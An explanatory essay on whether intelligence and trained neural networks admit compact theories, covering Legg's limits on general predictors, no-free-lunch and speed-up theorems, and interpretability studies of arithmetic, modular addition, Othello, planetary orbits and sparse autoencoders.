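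Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no method computers can run is nearly as short and general as Solomonoff's. This holds even under a very easy test, in which the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and "learns" a sequence if it ever stops making mistakes. The predictor only has to be a program that always gives an answer.

For any such predictor, we can build a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. We write down the opposite of its first guess, show it that digit, and do the same with each later guess. Suppose, for example, that the predictor first guesses 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The resulting sequence is 101010…, which has a simple pattern. A cleverer predictor could learn this sequence, but the same procedure would produce a different one that it gets wrong at every step.

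Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help much. The sequence can always continue with the digit the predictor considers less likely, so the predictor does no better than random guessing. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because no program can compute its guesses.

The sequence that defeats a predictor is also about as simple as the predictor, because a program for it needs only the predictor plus a fixed instruction, some c digits long, to output the opposite of each guess. Legg used this to derive a limit on simple predictors. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, meaning every sequence that some program of at most n digits generates. If the predictor's own complexity were n − c or less, the sequence that defeats it would have complexity of at most n, so the predictor would have to learn it, which is impossible. The predictor's complexity must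 therefore be more than n − c, which means that a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be at least about that complex itself.

Legg concluded that elegant and highly general theories of prediction "simply do not exist" unless we allow theories that no computer can carry out. This supports the view that intelligence is a collection of separate tricks less than it seems to, because a predictor for n = 1,000 may need only a little over 1,000 binary digits, few enough to fit in a text message.

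In a predictor that Legg describes, the extra digits store a single number rather than a collection of tricks. The predictor runs all programs of up to n digits in parallel, and predicts using one whose output agrees with the sequence so far. Some programs get stuck and never print another digit, and the predictor can't determine which ones to stop waiting for. Legg solves this by storing h, the number of programs that go on printing forever. The predictor waits until h programs have printed enough digits and then ignores the rest. Since there are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs, h takes up about n + 1 digits, plus a few to mark where it ends. The rest of the predictor is a short general method, but h is extremely hard to find.

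The complexity of a sequence is also a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. A predictor that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even if it starts with a million random digits. Another short program can learn every sequence that repeats a fixed block, however complicated the block is.

### What nobody can prove

Legg's other main theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about very general predictors. Given a consistent system of axioms and a large number n, we can write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds a proof that some particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. The program then prints that predictor and stops.

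This search program is short because it needs only a description of the axioms, instructions for listing proofs, and the number n. Even when n is a million, about 30 digits are enough to specify it. If the search succeeded, the program would be a description of the predictor it printed, so the predictor's complexity would be low. But a predictor that can learn everything up to complexity n must have a complexity of about n. For large enough n this is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. This means that although such predictors exist, no proof can identify one. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, the theorem applies once n is around 1,000.

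Legg inferred that at some point the development of very general predictors has to become mainly experimental. That describes how people develop AI well, though the theorem isn't the reason. The theorem only rules out proofs that a predictor succeeds on every sequence up to a given complexity, which is a very demanding property. Mathematicians can still prove that a predictor learns some large and useful class of sequences, and Legg's paper contains an example.

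### A short predictor that is far too slow

Legg uses a short example program to show which sequences cause the trouble. After seeing n digits, it runs every program up to n digits long for 2^(n+1) steps each. It keeps the programs whose output matches all n digits and continues for at least one more, then predicts the next digit using the first of these in a fixed order. Because each program runs for a limited number of steps, the predictor never waits indefinitely and no longer needs the number h.

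This one fixed program learns every sequence whose nth digit some program can compute in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large. That includes the binary digits of pi, the pattern of prime numbers, and practically anything else a computer could print. The program can fail only on sequences whose digits keep taking longer than this to compute. The 300th digit of such a sequence, for example, might take more than 2^300 steps, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Legg's theorems depend on sequences of this kind, which we will never encounter.

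But the predictor is far too slow to use. When n is 50, it has to run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each. That makes 2^102 steps, or about 5 × 10^30, to predict a single digit. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 160,000 years. Each further digit multiplies the number of steps by four. The predictor doesn't run a program of 1,000 digits until it has seen 1,000 digits of the sequence, and by then each prediction takes about 2^2002 steps, a number with more than 600 digits.

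Simplicity and generality are compatible in any world where we could live, and the obstacle is efficiency. A program of a few lines can learn every pattern that the world could feasibly produce, but it would take far too long. We would like to know whether a simple, general learner can also be fast.

Legg's argument still works if we count computing time as part of complexity. Every fast predictor fails on some sequence that takes little more work to produce than running the predictor, because we can run it and write down the opposite of each guess. Ciphers also rely on sequences that are much easier to produce than to predict. A short program with a secret 256-digit key can produce a long stream of digits in a fraction of a second, and the designers intend that nobody without the key can predict the next digit except by searching through an impractical number of keys. Legg's slow predictor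 would learn the stream given enough time.

But people can't predict such a stream either, and we still call them generally intelligent. A useful general learner only has to be good at the kinds of pattern our world contains. Legg's theorems don't address whether such a learner can be both simple and efficient, because they apply only to predictors that succeed on every sequence up to some complexity. Legg suggested limiting both the sequences and the predictors, and asking how quickly a predictor learns, but he warned that this would be much harder to analyse.

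Genewein and colleagues think that training today's large networks to predict text from the internet may approximate Solomonoff's method with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. They consider the arguments for this incomplete. Even if they are right, this would support a compact theory of the learning process, not of the trained network.

### Generality needs a regular world

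Efficient learners have to favour some patterns over others, and the "no free lunch" theorems show that no such preference can help on every problem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for classification, the task of putting labels on things. Suppose there are three mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, and all eight ways of labelling them are equally likely. If you learn that the first two are edible, the third is still equally likely to be edible or poisonous, so any method of predicting its label will be wrong half the time on average. With ten possible labels, every method would be wrong 90% of the time.

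The theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely, which means that past observations give no information about future ones. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under this assumption, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even after 1,000 years of blue skies. Almost all of the labellings in the average are as patternless as coin tosses, so the theorem mostly shows that no method is good at predicting data without patterns.

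If simple labellings are more likely than complicated ones, some methods do better than others. Lattimore and Hutter proved that when labellings occur with Solomonoff's weights, some method is wrong less than half the time once it has seen all but a fixed number of the labels in a very large set. They call this result "extremely weak". The method gains its advantage only when every label so far has been the same, in which case it guesses that the rest will be too. They also doubt that even the best method would do well without well-chosen examples.

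The no free lunch theorem shows that a successful learner must have assumptions that fit its world. These could be thousands of separate assumptions about faces, plants and grammar, or one broad assumption, such as that simple patterns are common. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that AI needs specialised knowledge of every field, or that no general-purpose method can work, though people sometimes cite it as proof of both. Salamon and colleagues ask how much of human success comes from special tuning for particular fields rather than from a general ability to learn from any source of data. No theorem can answer that, since the answer depends on what regularities the world has and how people exploit them.

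### Problems with no best method

Another theorem suggests that some problems might need endlessly many new tricks. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is another that is much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. For one such problem, we can always replace a program that takes a million steps with one that takes about 20, at least on large enough inputs, and then improve on the new program in the same way.

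*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) notes that the faster programs in the theorem also get longer, and that no program can generate the whole series of them. If learning were a problem like this, no finite theory could describe the best way to do it. But Blum constructed these problems specially for the proof, and the theorem doesn't show that learning, or any other problem people care about, is one of them. Even if learning is one, a simple method may be good enough, as Kosoy said of matrix multiplication.

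Hutter found a way around the theorem by counting only those programs that someone could prove to be correct and fast. He described a short program that takes any well-defined problem and searches through proofs for faster and faster ways of solving it, switching to the best one it has found. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the running time on an input x as

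5·t(x) + d·s(x) + c

where t(x) is the proven time limit of any one of these correct programs, s(x) is the time it takes to compute that limit, and c and d are constants that depend on the program but not on x. On large inputs, if the time limit is easy to compute, Hutter's program is therefore only about five times slower than the best provable method. Hutter also showed that the fastest program for a problem is among the shortest that provably solve it, which seems to be just what someone who believes in compact theories would want.

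The constant c can be enormous because it includes the time it takes to find the right proof. There are about 2^1000 strings of 1,000 binary digits, so a blind search for a proof of that length could take around 10^300 steps. Hutter's program is short and eventually fast, but the stars would burn out long before it became fast. Like Legg's slow predictor, it is short because it searches for the solution instead of containing it, and the search takes too long. Evolution and the training of neural networks are also searches, but they use feedback along the way, so they can need far less computation than trying every possibility.

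### Computation without shortcuts

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, doubts that there will be a general theory of learning machines for a different reason. He argues that many systems are *computationally irreducible*, which means that the only way to learn their state after a million steps is to work through all million steps. The motion of the Moon is reducible, because astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead without simulating every day in between. Salamon and colleagues infer from Wolfram's earlier work that no finite intelligence could gain predictive insight into every possible system.

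This limits all minds equally, whether they are simple or complicated inside. It also concerns how long it takes to work out what a system will do, while a compact theory only has to be short. Wolfram's typical examples have very short complete descriptions, because their rules fit on one line, but there is no quick way to get from the rule to its consequences. Irreducibility therefore doesn't show that intelligence has no compact theory, though it could mean that such a theory tells us little about what a particular mind will do.

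*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024) extended the idea to trained systems. Wolfram looked for the simplest systems that could still learn. One was a row of cells in three colours, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 27 combinations, so the rule is a list of 27 outcomes. Wolfram wanted a pattern that would last exactly 40 steps. He started with a rule that does nothing, changed one outcome at a time at random, and discarded changes that took the pattern further from the goal. This worked, but different runs reached the goal in completely different ways, and he saw no clear mechanism in any of the results.

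In another experiment, each cell could use either of two rules at each step, and the goal was a pattern that lasts 50 steps. Wolfram could build a simple solution himself by using the second rule in just one well-chosen place. Random changes usually found complicated solutions instead. He also used 50,000 random changes to train a system of this kind to compute a simple mathematical function fairly accurately, and again it was hard to say how the system worked.

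Wolfram concludes that machine learning finds complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building orderly mechanisms, much as someone might build a wall out of whatever stones are lying around. The wall's pattern has no explanation beyond the fact that those stones were there and they fitted. He therefore expects no "general narrative explanation" of what trained systems do, and no general science of machine learning in the traditional mathematical sense.

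Wolfram allows that irreducible systems always contain what he calls pockets of reducibility, features that follow simple laws, such as the pressure of a gas. Large neural networks also show some regularities, such as the smooth decline of their error during training. But he doubts whether we will learn anything from them about how a network processes information.

Wolfram's experiments are good evidence that a very simple training procedure can produce solutions that look messy even when a tidy one exists, but weaker evidence that the mess has no explanation. He expects the computations he found to be irreducible but doesn't prove it, and a mechanism can exist even if it is hard to see in a picture. His systems were also tiny, and he trained most of them by random changes rather than gradient descent. Training large networks on highly structured data might produce tidier solutions, or even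 messier ones. No theorem in this section settles which, but researchers can examine the inner workings of trained networks.

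## Do trained networks learn algorithms or bags of heuristics?

Arithmetic is a useful test case because it has short, exact, well-known algorithms. If a language model has learned one of them, researchers have a good chance of recognising it inside the network. If they find a collection of special rules even for arithmetic, we have some reason to expect the same for abilities with no known algorithm.

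### How language models do sums

A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or numbers. It passes them through a stack of layers. Llama3-8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from one token to another, and thousands of *neurons*. A neuron combines its inputs into a single number, its *activation*. After the last layer, the model scores every possible next token, and the highest-scoring token is its best guess.

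Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of four language models that do arithmetic. They gave a model a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", but replaced one part's output with its output for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the part mattered for the calculation. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network compute the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced all activations outside this circuit with averages, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

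Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, mattered much for any one operation, and most of these followed simple patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number, or when the two numbers are equal.

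No neuron of this kind can compute 226 − 68 alone, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of all answers from 150 to 180, a second raises the scores of answers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two put 158, 168 and 178 in the lead, and of these, the third raises only 158. The real model combines many more neurons, and each one raises the right answer's score only slightly.

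The model depends on these neurons for most of its accuracy. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fitted the type, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, they switched off 25 neurons per layer whose rules fitted the given problem, and accuracy dropped almost to zero. They also found no sign that the model had used a different mechanism to produce its answers earlier in training.

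This is good evidence that the models don't use the method children learn at school, but weaker evidence that the rules fully describe the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues could label 91% of the important neurons, but they counted a neuron as matching a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule covers. They also chose the types of rule by looking at the patterns. Single neurons may also be the wrong units to study if networks store overlapping features across many of them.

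*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether the same neurons also handle word problems and Python code. In three Llama models, it found a core of neurons that matter in all three formats. Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right in code but only 75% when they were written as plain arithmetic, and other operations also sometimes failed in one format but not another. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed it in another, copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

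So these models seem to reuse one set of arithmetic neurons across contexts, rather than having a separate set for each kind of text. But the copied activations may already contain the answer, in which case the repair shows only that the rest of the network can use it. The neurons' roles were also less stable than this result suggests. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons got exactly the same labels in all three formats.

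Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, trained two language models to multiply three- to five-digit numbers without writing down any steps. The models got the first and last digits of the answer right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

To see why, consider 812 × 623 = 505,876. The last digit depends only on 2 × 3. The first digit depends mostly on the leading digits, since multiplying a three-digit number starting with 81 by one starting with 62 always gives a result between 502,200 and 515,151. But the middle digits depend on nearly every digit of both numbers, and on the carries from other columns. Deng and colleagues conclude that the models first learn shortcuts that need few digits, and add more complicated ones only when necessary.

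The models clearly hadn't learned an algorithm for long multiplication, because it would have gotten the middle digits right too. But they had at most 64,800 examples to learn from, while there are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, and few people could do these problems in their heads. The experiment is better evidence of which solutions networks find first than of which they would eventually find.

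### Addition on a clock

The best example of a network learning a real algorithm comes from *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face. Eight hours after 6 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 6 + 8 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small one-layer network to add on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised these but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right too. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

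Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network did it. The network represents the number a as a point on a circle, at an angle of wa, where w is the angle between neighbouring hours. The point's coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). To add b, the network has to turn the point by a further angle of wb. Such a turn moves the point (1, 0) to (cos(wb), sin(wb)), and the point (0, 1) to (−sin(wb), cos(wb)). The point for a is cos(wa) times the first of these plus sin(wa) times the second, so its new coordinates are

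cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network can therefore find the position of a + b by multiplying and adding the coordinates of a and b. It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right hour.

On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, with coordinates (−1, 0). The formulas give (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, the answers 1 and 3 get 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side of the clock from 2, gets −1.

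On a single circle with 113 hours, neighbouring hours are only about 3 degrees apart, so the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, and a small error could put them ahead. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from several circles. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five, which went round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as fast as the basic one. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one hour off scores about −2.

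Nanda and colleagues found that removing the five speeds from the network's computation reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything at other speeds improved it slightly. The network has over 200,000 weights, but a few lines of trigonometry and five speeds account for 95% of the variation in its scores. This is among the best examples anyone has found of a compact theory of a trained network. It also shows that gradient descent can find a tidy solution, which the random changes used in most of Wolfram's experiments did not. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a network that does the sums with pictures.

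But similar networks don't always use this method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls it the "clock" algorithm and describes an alternative, the "pizza". A pizza network takes the point halfway between a and b. For 8 and 6 on a 12-hour clock, this point lies in the direction of 7 o'clock. For 2 and 0, whose sum is also 2, it lies in the direction of 1 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on the line between 1 and 7 o'clock, so the network can find the answer from the line. The method fails for opposite hours, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every such line. The network can handle these pairs by using other circles as well.

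Small changes in a network's width, or in how strongly it uses attention, can switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Many networks run several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some use even more complicated methods. If five numbers and a few formulas explain one network but a slightly different network needs another explanation, the theory of how networks do modular addition is less compact than it first seemed.

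*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means the number is 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it is 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 fits both. The paper shows that the neurons in these networks work in a similar but less exact way. Each neuron is active for a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the right answer is the one all the sets share.

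They also prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours. By their formula, on a 113-hour clock, four circles with random speeds give at least an even chance that the right answer's score beats every other score by a tenth of its own value. Twelve circles are enough to give the same chance on a clock with a million hours. The networks they trained, which had up to four layers, followed the predicted pattern on clocks of many sizes. This is a real gain in compactness, but the abstract algorithm leaves out how each network computes its sets.

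The description also resembles a bag of heuristics. Each neuron raises the scores of a class of answers, and the network picks the answer with the highest total, just as in 226 − 68. But here we can work out from a short rule which answers' scores each neuron must raise and why the correct answer always scores highest.

### Helices and lookup tables

Language models seem to learn something between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how three models add numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had also examined two of them, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and the third is a later version of Llama3-8B. The paper finds that these models represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral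 staircase. Height on the helix gives the number's size, and direction gives, for the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, its last digit.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on the wrong sum and replaced its activations with a helix for the right number. This had nearly 90% of the effect of inserting the real activations for that number. They also traced the stages of the calculation. Attention heads in layers 9 to 14 move the helices of a and b to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and later layers read off the answer. They conclude that the models use the clock algorithm.

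They could not show exactly how the neurons combine the two helices, which is the central step of that algorithm. They also note that the algorithm may be only one of several methods the models use together. GPT-J gets about a fifth of these sums wrong. The helix describes addition and subtraction well but misses part of what the model uses for multiplication and division.

The clock and the bag of heuristics, found in the same models, may largely be two descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 10 will be active for numbers with certain last digits, and one that takes its input from the line will be active for numbers above or below some size. These would look like two of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. They say that such circles are only part of a more complex mechanism. If they are right, the helix gives a compact account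 of how the models represent numbers, but not yet of everything the models do with them.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer. Another computes its last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely. The network combines the two results to get 95.

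Neither path is enough by itself, but together they could give the exact answer. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the rough estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit settles it. A table of 100 pairs of last digits and a good enough estimate would work for sums of any size. This algorithm is unusual. It relies partly on memorised facts, but so does the method children learn, which requires knowing that 6 + 9 is 15. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when Claude is asked how it got the answer, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. So we can't find out which method a model used just by asking it.

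### Othello and the planets

Arithmetic may be unusual, so researchers have also asked whether networks learn how a small world works, such as Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's pieces. They trained an eight-layer network to predict legal moves using only lists of earlier moves. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the network's activations, although its training data never described the board.

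This looked like evidence that the network had learned the rules of the game. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined how the network works out the state of the board and found many independent rules that each handle a small part of it. The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a single short algorithm, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

The network could hardly have used the obvious algorithm, which starts with the four pieces already on the board and updates the position after every move. A game can last 60 moves, and eight layers leave room for only a few updates in a row. One commenter on the work thought a set of rules working in parallel might be close to the best this kind of network can do. The finding may therefore reflect the network's shape as much as the kind of solution gradient descent tends to find.

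In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested Othello networks by fine-tuning them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed exactly the same moves as the right ones. The networks seem to have learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all their original training required.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on the motion of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit to the data. Newton's law of gravity explains all these orbits. Under this law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything like this law, they trained it further to predict the force, then had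 a computer search for the formula that best matched its force predictions.

They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not involve distance. The same procedure found Newton's law when they applied it to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics. The five formulas may only mean that the network's force predictions were too poor for any formula to fit, but in either case it had not learned a law it could apply to a new question.

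In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network therefore had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it learned this only roughly. Without an accurate map of space, it couldn't calculate distances, let alone forces.

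Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler data, with ordinary coordinates and some random noise to make the predictions more stable. When a network received 100 earlier positions, its activations contained an almost perfect description of the planet's elliptical orbit, as in the laws that Johannes Kepler found before Newton, whereas the activations of a network that received only two contained an almost perfect description of the force on the planet. Each network represented the other's quantities less accurately.

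The ellipse is also a compact theory of the orbit, and the networks that used it made better predictions. So a network that has not found Newton's law may have found another short law instead of a bag of heuristics. But Liu and colleagues only showed that they could read the right quantities from the network's activations. Vafa and colleagues had set a harder test by asking whether a network uses such quantities when it learns a new task, and we don't know whether the new networks would pass it.

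### When is a bag of heuristics an algorithm?

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an online essay, takes the most general view of these findings. It argues that neural networks consist of many heuristics, which it defines as simple, understandable functions learned from training data, and that later layers build on the results of earlier ones. On this view, a network handles new problems by combining its heuristics in new ways, and a large enough bag of heuristics could produce any ability, including general intelligence.

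One objection to the heuristics view is that it can't be wrong, because, as the essay acknowledges, we can describe any computation as a combination of simple steps if we allow enough of them. For example, a computer chip multiplies numbers with thousands of logic gates, each of which follows a rule such as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". Each gate is as simple as any heuristic, but together they carry out an exact algorithm.

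The chip's design is compact because a short program can lay out the gates for numbers of any length. This suggests that a better question about a network is whether a short rule generates its list of heuristics. For modular addition, one does. For Othello, one might, since the rules for flipping pieces are the same all over the board, but nobody has shown that a short description produces the network's actual rules. For arithmetic in language models, the neurons fall into a few families, and the helix explains some of those families, but no known principle explains why one neuron's range should run from 150 to 180.

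The hypothesis that a bag of heuristics is enough for general ability may still be right. The arithmetic neurons that work for sums, stories and code are mild evidence for it, because they show that a network can reuse the same parts in different settings. But the orbit network shows that heuristics can be nearly perfect for one task and useless for a closely related one. Nobody has yet shown that heuristics alone account for a network's ability to handle a wide range of new problems well.

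Written reasoning changes the question because it lets a model take many small steps instead of one large one. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. In theory, even a very simple predictor can carry out any algorithm this way, as long as it gets each step right.

Deng and colleagues tested this by training models to multiply with four traditional methods. Without written steps, the models got 73% of the problems right. With ordinary long multiplication they got 86%, and with the ancient Egyptian method 98%. The Egyptian method takes more steps than the others, but each step is easy because it only involves doubling or adding. To multiply 24 by 13, we double 24 repeatedly to get 48, 96 and 192. Since 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, we then add 24 + 96 + 192 to get 312.

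A model that works like this carries out a real algorithm in its text, where we can read it, even if the network does every doubling with a bag of heuristics. But Deng and colleagues supplied the Egyptian method in the training examples, so the models in this experiment didn't discover it.

Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, hint at what models do without such lessons. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in online text, so a model that relied on memorised rules should do best on that. A model that moved one letter at a time and occasionally slipped should do best on small shifts. When GPT-4 writes out its reasoning, it shows both patterns. It does unusually well on 13, but otherwise tends to do better on smaller shifts. The second pattern could also come from a heuristic for moving one letter that the model can apply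 only so many times in a row, though this is hard to tell apart from an algorithm carried out unreliably.

### From small tasks to large models

Experiments on small tasks can settle what is possible, because that takes only one clear example. The modular addition experiments show that ordinary training can produce a network with a short and nearly complete explanation, and that researchers can find that explanation. The experiments with Othello and the planets show that good predictions don't guarantee that a network has learned the rules that generated the data.

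These studies can't show how common each outcome is in the most capable models. Nanda and colleagues gave their network a single task with an exact solution, and trained it for 40,000 passes through the same few thousand examples. A language model learns addition along with everything else in its training text, and training puts much less pressure on it to perfect addition. The language models whose internals researchers have studied in the most detail are also far smaller and less capable than the best current ones. A larger model might have room for more special cases, or it might learn general methods that smaller models don't.

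Researchers also tend to find what they know how to look for. A neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 is easy to recognise on a plot, and so is a circle. In arithmetic, researchers can compare the network with known algorithms. But nobody knows a short algorithm for most of what large models do, such as judging whether an argument is convincing, so researchers could overlook one even if the network had learned it.

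## Is the tangle in the network, the training or the tools?

A circuit for arithmetic is a small part of a language model. When researchers tried to read whole networks neuron by neuron, they could not make sense of much of what they saw. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, in which one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, meaning they seem to have several unrelated functions. If most neurons are like this, a list of what each one responds to explains very little.

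### More features than neurons

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. A feature here is anything about the input that the network tracks, such as whether a picture contains a wheel.

Take a network with two neurons and three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees apart:

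A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the two activations by the feature's coordinates and adding the results. When only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), which gives a reading of 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Many networks treat negative readings as zero, so they would recover A perfectly. The readings become inaccurate when two features occur together. With A and B, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both readings are 0.5, half of what they should be. Storing a third feature in two activations still causes few errors if the features are rare. If each feature occurs in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, the readings are wrong for only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them.

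Larger networks have room for far more features. With 1,000 neurons, at most 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but two random directions typically overlap by only about 3%, so a network could store many thousands of features with little interference. Storing features this way makes single neurons hard to interpret. Even in the small example, the first neuron responds to all three features.

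If networks work like this, researchers have to untangle the activations before they can study them. Their main tool for this has been the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns a set of activations x into a much longer list of numbers f, none of them negative, and then rebuilds x from f as well as it can. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

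where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term measures the error. The second pushes most of the numbers in f to zero, so that the autoencoder has to describe each x with only a few of them, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Given enough examples from the two-neuron network, an autoencoder with three numbers should find the directions A, B and C. Researchers then look at which texts or images make each number large, and treat it as a candidate feature.

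Sparse autoencoders have revealed features that researchers weren't looking for. In language models, some of these features are active when the text mentions a person or place the model has learned facts about. By adjusting them, researchers could make a model invent answers to questions it would otherwise decline, or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Neel Nanda, who worked on the modular addition network and now runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thinks sparse autoencoders are good for this kind of discovery. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

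The rebuilt activations are also only roughly right. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at one layer of a language model with the best autoencoder's version makes the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (December 2025) still saw no sign of the error going away. They noted that larger autoencoders find new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, which suggests that the error isn't just noise from overlapping features. It also means that the list of features keeps growing as autoencoders improve.

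### Giving up on full understanding

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the search for short mechanistic explanations was probably hopeless from the start. A leading model's weights take terabytes to store, while an explanation people can hold in their heads has to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If such an explanation existed, they argue, engineers could probably have made the model far smaller.

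A kilobyte is a billionth of a terabyte, so this is a very demanding standard. A 1,000-page textbook takes up about three megabytes, which is less than 1/300,000 the size of a one-terabyte model. The argument also assumes that an explanation has to perform the model's tasks. Many of the weights presumably store facts, such as the names of towns, and a theory of how the model works could leave those facts out.

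Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that these cases are often the dangerous ones. An explanation that leaves them out could be compact and true without making anyone safer.

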